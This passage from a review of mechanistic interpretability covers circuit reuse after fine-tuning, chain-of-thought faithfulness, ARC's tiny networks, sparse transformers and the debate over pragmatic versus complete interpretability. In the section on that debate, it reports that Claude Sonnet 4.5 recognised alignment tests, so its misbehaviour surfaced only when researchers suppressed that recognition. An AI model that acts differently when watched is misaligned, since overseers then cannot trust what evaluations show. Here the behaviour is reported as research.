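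Across nine pairs of models, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled ones. The clearest comparison involves three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap closed, school maths | Gap closed, competition maths (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
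| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

The two hybrids tested with random vectors in place of the original ones performed worse than their base models, so the vectors' directions matter. The hybrid still relies on the reasoning model to decide when to intervene, so it shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but not that it can determine when to take them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures for distillation may reflect either new mechanisms or inadequate vectors.

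These three models also learned from different data. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by training two versions of the same base model on identical data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features nearly unique to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. They attribute this to the training signal, since imitation forces a model to adopt the teacher's whole chain of reasoning, while a reward for the final answer does not.

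Distillation can reuse parts of the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B that caused backtracking when they added it to the activations of a distilled version, but not when they added it to those of the base model. The representation existed before distillation, but its connection to backtracking was new.

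The evidence on whether reinforcement learning reuses what a model already has is also mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve, within 64 attempts each, all 29 of the school maths problems it had seemed to solve only after reinforcement learning. In a related model, a short run of reinforcement learning mostly improved the formatting of answers, but longer training also raised the share of correct answers, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

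In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a toy transformer to rewrite strings by simple rules, then rewarded it for reducing long strings to the right symbol within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, where applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit, the pretrained model solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". Qwen3-4B showed a similar change on logic-circuit problems. The researchers examined the models' written steps but not their internals, so the new procedures might still use circuits formed before reinforcement learning.

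### How far the evidence for reuse extends

Later training appears mainly to reuse pretrained circuits, strengthening them or changing when they act. Distillation is the most likely exception. But detailed evidence that circuits are preserved comes from few cases. The box study covers one base model, three fine-tuned versions and one task. The study of hints traces circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but its attention swaps cover only one pair of checkpoints in each of two model families. The work on reasoning hybrids includes models of up to 32 billion parameters but covers only maths. It tests whether a base model can perform certain steps, but does not identify the circuits responsible for those steps.

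Most of the circuit studies also compare attention heads, but important changes may occur elsewhere. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) replaced only the MLPs of a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with those of its base model. The resulting model showed little sign of reasoning. A comparison limited to heads could have found the attention circuits intact and missed the changes that mattered most.

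A circuit from a pretrained model is a good first guess about its fine-tuned version, but researchers need to test it again. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits throughout supervised fine-tuning and found that they kept changing, so a circuit located before fine-tuning was a poor guide to which weights to update.

### Computation that passes through written text

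Toy circuits usually explain how a network gets from a prompt to an answer in one forward pass. A reasoning model may run thousands of passes first, each adding a token that later passes can read. If $x$ is the prompt, $c$ a possible chain of thought and $a$ the answer, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, c).$$

A circuit traced at the answer token explains at most how the model gets from one particular chain of thought to the answer. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 6 + 45 and writes "102" along the way. The forward pass that produces 147 only has to add 45 to a number already in the text. Patching the original 17 during that pass may have little effect, even though the 17 helped determine the answer through the earlier passes that wrote "102".

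*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the written tokens as the only information that persists from one pass to the next. Models also store keys and values for earlier tokens, but they can recompute these from the text. The tokens can carry this information without accurately explaining the reasoning to a human reader.

Writing out reasoning before answering can also change how much a known circuit affects the answer. When Tulu-3-8B did this, its rate of following misleading hints fell from 84 to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92 to 64% on knowledge questions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps most when the model can recompute the answer from the question. A prediction based only on the circuit for immediate answers would greatly overestimate that circuit's effect on arithmetic answers given after reasoning.

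*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a model for correct answers does not ensure that its written reasoning steps produce those answers. In a distilled 7B model, Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features in their approximation of what training had changed. Removing those features from the approximation more than halved the length of the model's responses without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

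To trace a full chain of thought, researchers would have to follow causes through both the activations and the text. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that this takes a great deal of computation for long chains. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched activations across the written steps of maths problems in one fairly small model. It found a distributed set of heads with overlapping roles, but measured their effect only on the first token of the final answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes changing the text instead, which takes less computation. Researchers can give the model a correct chain of thought, one with a small error, or irrelevant text of the same length, and see whether the answer changes.

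## Very small models that resist explanation and models built to bridge the gap

By a strict enough standard, researchers understand hardly any trained networks, even very small ones, yet looking for a toy model's circuit in a larger model assumes that they understand the toy. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. In *AlgZoo*, the post introducing the collection, ARC's researchers say they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters but failed to understand one with 432, despite substantial effort.

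### What ARC counts as understanding

Circuit studies usually test an explanation by removing or replacing parts of a network. ARC instead asks whether the explanation accounts for how well the network performs. Someone who understands why a network is right 95% of the time should be able to derive a figure close to 95% from its weights, without testing it on examples. ARC calls such a derivation a mechanistic estimate and judges it in two ways.

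The more practical test compares the mechanistic estimate with random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, running it on $N$ random inputs gives an estimate with a mean squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 inputs typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it gets at least as close with the same amount of computation. The test is demanding because a tiny network takes almost no time to run.

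ARC assesses how fully a network is understood using a method it calls surprise accounting. Researchers add up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. Checking that a weight is positive, when it could just as easily have been negative, adds one bit to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. This rules out explanations that are little more than a list of everything the network does.

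### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, not transformers, so they read one number at a time and update a few hidden values $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}\,h_t + W_{hi}\,x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W_{oh}\,h_n.$$

The simplest version reads two numbers, has two hidden neurons and ten parameters, and only has to find the smaller number. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a hand-built one that is always right:

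$$W_{hi} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{oh} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the inputs are 3 and 5, the hidden values after the first step are 3 and 0. The second step computes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 and 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The logits are then 2 and −2, so the network outputs the first position, which holds the 3. For any inputs, the logits are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$.

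The trained network is slightly less tidy and makes about one mistake in 13,000. The difference between its logits is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions. In four of these, comparing the sizes of two coefficients shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer is right as long as two coefficients are nearly equal, and training made them equal to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation training needed.

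Checking every region quickly becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their results roughly matched sampling, but they were less sure that they fully understood the network.

The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers as input, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately do. For example, after the inputs 2, 5 and 7, one neuron holds about 5, the largest of the inputs before the latest one, and another holds about 2, the amount by which 7 exceeds 5. Two others track the maximum of the inputs with one particular earlier input left out. This is useful because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the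 largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

The researchers extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built ones. The other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation add up. The researchers therefore knew a good algorithm for the task, but they did not know how the trained network does the task and could not derive that network's accuracy.

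### Size, depth and structure

The 432-parameter network shows that having few parameters does not by itself make a network easy to explain. The modular-addition toy has about 500 times as many parameters, yet researchers can describe far more of what it does, because a few trigonometric formulas fit most of its neurons. Part of the contrast comes from how the explanations were judged, since the tests of the addition toy did not require anyone to derive its accuracy from its weights, but the regularity of its solution clearly matters too.

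A large network can even be easier to explain than a small one by ARC's own measure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, or about 328,000 weights. Its method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the mean, covariance and some higher-order corrections. With the same amount of computation, this method estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the error. The paper also proves that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width.

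These networks were untrained, which is a serious limitation. In wide layers, random weights produce approximately normal activations, but training can create structure that a normal approximation misses. The method also becomes less accurate with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is 4/256 in their main example. The 432-parameter network runs for ten steps with 16 neurons, a ratio of 10/16. The comparison is rough because this network reuses the same weights at each step, but it suggests that being deep and narrow may be a bigger obstacle than having many parameters.

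ARC's tiny networks undermine the idea that researchers could explain a model completely if it were small enough. ARC argues that understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, because large models can easily do the tasks in its collection. That doesn't quite follow, because a large model has room for a more regular method than a network with only 16 neurons, which has to use each neuron for several purposes.

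### Simplified stand-ins on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers rarely try to explain a model completely. They usually replace part of it with something simpler, check that the replacement behaves like the original, and then study the replacement. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the replacement and the original still agree on new kinds of input.

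Researchers trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer and a residual stream of width 32, to close brackets in the right order. The brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to ten deep. The first layer learned to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second used this to attend to the most recent bracket still open. The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most in a sample of training sentences.

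With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures that had appeared in training. Two strings have the same structure if their brackets open and close in the same pattern, even if the bracket types differ, as in "([])" and "{()}". On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have concluded that the transformer had learned less than it had.

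The procedure keeps the directions that vary most in the sample and drops those that hardly vary, even if the model uses them to tell positions apart in an unfamiliar sentence. Simplifications that don't depend on data can also mislead. Friedman and colleagues tried one that made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. This version matched the original model until brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. A researcher relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

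The same thing happened in larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of nesting. Simplified versions of these models were less faithful on more deeply nested Java and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, and seemed larger when the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller when many nearby clues pointed to the answer.

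This problem applies to any stand-in for a model, including a transcoder that replaces an MLP or a circuit in which averages replace the other heads. Agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones, which are often the reason researchers want an explanation. A toy transformer is an even riskier stand-in for a language model because nobody has fitted it to that model. Friedman and colleagues' results show that researchers have to measure the gap, but they don't show how large it is elsewhere, because the team simplified only attention, and only in fairly small models.

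### Language models with few active neurons

Some researchers train a model that is simpler from the start instead of simplifying a finished one. The following two designs are meant to reduce superposition by making each part of the network do fewer things.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once. Its model has five layers and about 22 million parameters, excluding embeddings. It was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, which are more complex than sums or brackets. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but keeps only the eight strongest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.

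The neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary (dense) model. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from limiting activity rather than from the extra width.

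The circuits were also small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Keeping only 11 MLP neurons across the five layers preserved 95% of that probability, and removing those 11 reduced it to a fifth. One of the 11 responds to hunger, and forcing it strongly negative made "eat" much less likely. Of 15 other prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. These circuits include only MLP neurons, so they don't show how the attention patterns are computed.

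Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test interpretability tools, because its neurons provide a known answer to check the results against. A transcoder recovered what the neurons write to the residual stream better than a sparse autoencoder did, with an average similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.47. They then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. This shows what happens when a network has to compress a known set of features, but a dense model trained directly on text might not have the same features to compress.

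### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between neurons. They trained models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

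The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. When sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing the circuit alone severely damaged performance, so the models depended on it.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

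The circuit for closing lists is less tidy but more informative about transfer. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, and so does one open bracket in 20 tokens. The circuit should therefore close a long nested list as if it were flat, and the full model did the same. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should have the opposite effect, and it did in the model.

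Gao and colleagues found that making lists longer caused similar errors in dense models of comparable ability. Friedman's results show why this kind of test is needed: it used the explanation to predict behaviour on unusual inputs, and the prediction also held in models that had not been simplified. But dense models could make these errors for some other reason. To show that they also average the brackets, researchers would have to find the averaged signal and change it.

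| | Few active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | Few connections (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Simple children's stories | Python code |
| Typical size | 5 layers, width 256, 8,192 neurons per MLP | 8 layers, width 2,048 |
| Restriction | 8 neurons active per MLP at each token | As few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, and 1 in 4 activations |
| Cost at equal ability | 8 times as many MLP neurons | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
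| Circuits | Median of 12 neurons for one prediction | About 16 times smaller than in dense models |
| Largest scale | 16,384 neurons per MLP | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

The models in both approaches are far smaller than production models. In the widest and most restricted model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, 22.9% of the neurons were almost never active. Gao and colleagues could not keep their circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues did find that, for a fixed number of nonzero weights, a wider model was both more capable and easier to interpret. This is further evidence against blaming size alone, although a wider model requires more compute to run.

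The clean circuits are not typical even of these sparse models. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that they could have traced the circuit without already knowing the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can each be explained separately, far more than in dense models. The sparse models also differ from production models in architecture. Most have no position encoding, and a separate table handles predictions that depend only on the previous token.

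### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this with a four-layer dense model and a four-layer sparse one. They added a "bridge" before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge is a pair of maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that the translations were accurate and a run could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

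They could then change something understandable in the sparse model and carry the change across. One channel in the sparse model records the type of quotation mark. If its value at token $t$ is $s_t$ for a double mark and $s'_t$ for a single one, the change to the dense model's activations is

$$\Delta h_t = \lambda\,(s'_t - s_t)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark. In a second task, a similar change made the model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect was weaker.

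The experiment shows that the dense model has directions corresponding to two of the sparse model's features, and that changing them affects its output as expected. This does not establish that the dense model follows the same steps as the sparse one, since a direction can control an answer regardless of which circuit uses it. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They suggest saving computation by training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

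### Real models and measurable tasks, or complete explanations

The resources these methods require are one reason researchers disagree about what to study. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular-addition study, and his team announced that they had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends working on real models and measuring progress by "proxy tasks", testable problems that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. Gao (2025) soon replied with a personal defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

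Nanda's team starts from the premise that the behaviours that matter most for safety now occur in large models and did not occur in earlier ones. Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. A two-layer toy model could not have shown this problem. The example supports using simple methods, since the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% figure is harder to interpret, because the intervention might itself cause some misbehaviour. Google DeepMind recognises that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

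Gao replies that future systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who understands why it works has a better chance of predicting the failure. The list-length errors are a small example, because an explanation of one model predicted a weakness in others. Nobody has yet used a fully explained small model to make a comparable prediction about a production model.

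The two sides also judge the field's record differently. Nanda's team is disappointed, citing the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, the way models compensate for ablations, and the lack of any sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use. Gao points out that each head in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit has 64 channels, while his team's circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. This is progress, but he accepts that training new models to be interpretable complicates the comparison.

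He does not expect weight-sparse models to reach the frontier. He hopes they will reveal patterns that recur in larger models and make the next, larger model easier to interpret. This depends on circuits being similar across scales. Attempts to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's have worked for some pairs of models and barely at all for others.

Nanda's team argues that researchers can easily fool themselves without a concrete task. In 2024 the team spent much of its time making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false.

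Gao agrees that feedback is essential but thinks that complete explanations can provide it. One test he proposes is to replace a model's activations with values simulated from written explanations and measure how much performance drops. He said that every method available at the time scored zero on the strictest tests. Tigges and colleagues have since had some success with a test of this type on single neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their test did not cover a whole computation, but it shows that researchers can apply such measures to models much larger than toys.

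The deepest disagreement is over whether partial understanding is enough. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to some newer tools that describe a model's activations in words, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the description may include reasoning that did not occur. More generally, a partial explanation of a large model might be wrong because of something in the part nobody examined.

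A commenter on Gao's essay uses this point to argue against the ambitious approach. To be certain of any answer about a model, a researcher would have to account for all of the model's detail to show that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. The commenter considers this unattainable and adds that compensating heads make even approximate guarantees difficult in practice. ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter model supports this view. Researchers can still test partial explanations by using them to predict what a model will do on new inputs or after an intervention, but these tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try. Deriving a model's accuracy from its weights would avoid this limit, but so far it works only for tiny trained networks.

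Nanda's team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives particular weight to the next two to five. A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* answers that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have provided one. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from incremental work. Neither side wants the other to stop. Google DeepMind describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and claims that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

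### From toy to real model in small steps

Liu proposes changing one feature at a time, which lets researchers keep using toy models without assuming that their findings transfer. When a toy model and a real one differ, researchers can try to locate the difference instead of discarding the toy. Liu also recommends working from either end, by making the simple case more complex or the real one simpler. One of his students kept adding complexity to a simple dataset but could not make it reproduce a large model's strange behaviour. The group then noticed that the real data had an adjustable parameter that could make it simpler.

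Several of the most informative experiments on transfer have this form. Olsson and colleagues smeared the keys of one-layer toy models, and Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2, a larger model. Both groups could attribute their results to the part they changed because they left most of the model alone.

Bridging the gap is harder when the small and large models differ more. Design choices interact, so the effect of changing one can depend on the others, as it did for optimiser and architecture in the experiments on number embeddings. Small models also lack some abilities, such as answering multiple-choice questions, which is missing in the smaller versions of Chinchilla. Liu expects moving from simple to complex data to be the hardest step, because it requires understanding the data itself.

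His method also needs a starting point that researchers understand. A commenter on Gao's essay suggests fully explaining one-layer models first, then two-layer and four-layer models. Meeting ARC's standard could take a long time even for one-layer models. A less strict standard may be enough to find where a behaviour changes, since researchers can measure a circuit's size or effect at each step without accounting for every weight.

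The 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released are well suited to this. They cover seven MLP widths and five limits on how many neurons can be active, including no limit. All share the same random seed and order of training data, and the researchers saved a checkpoint of each model at every tenth of its training. Researchers could trace a circuit from the sparsest model to an ordinary dense one to find where its neurons begin to serve several functions. All 35 models have five layers and were trained on children's stories, so extending the comparison to deeper models or broader text would require training new ones.
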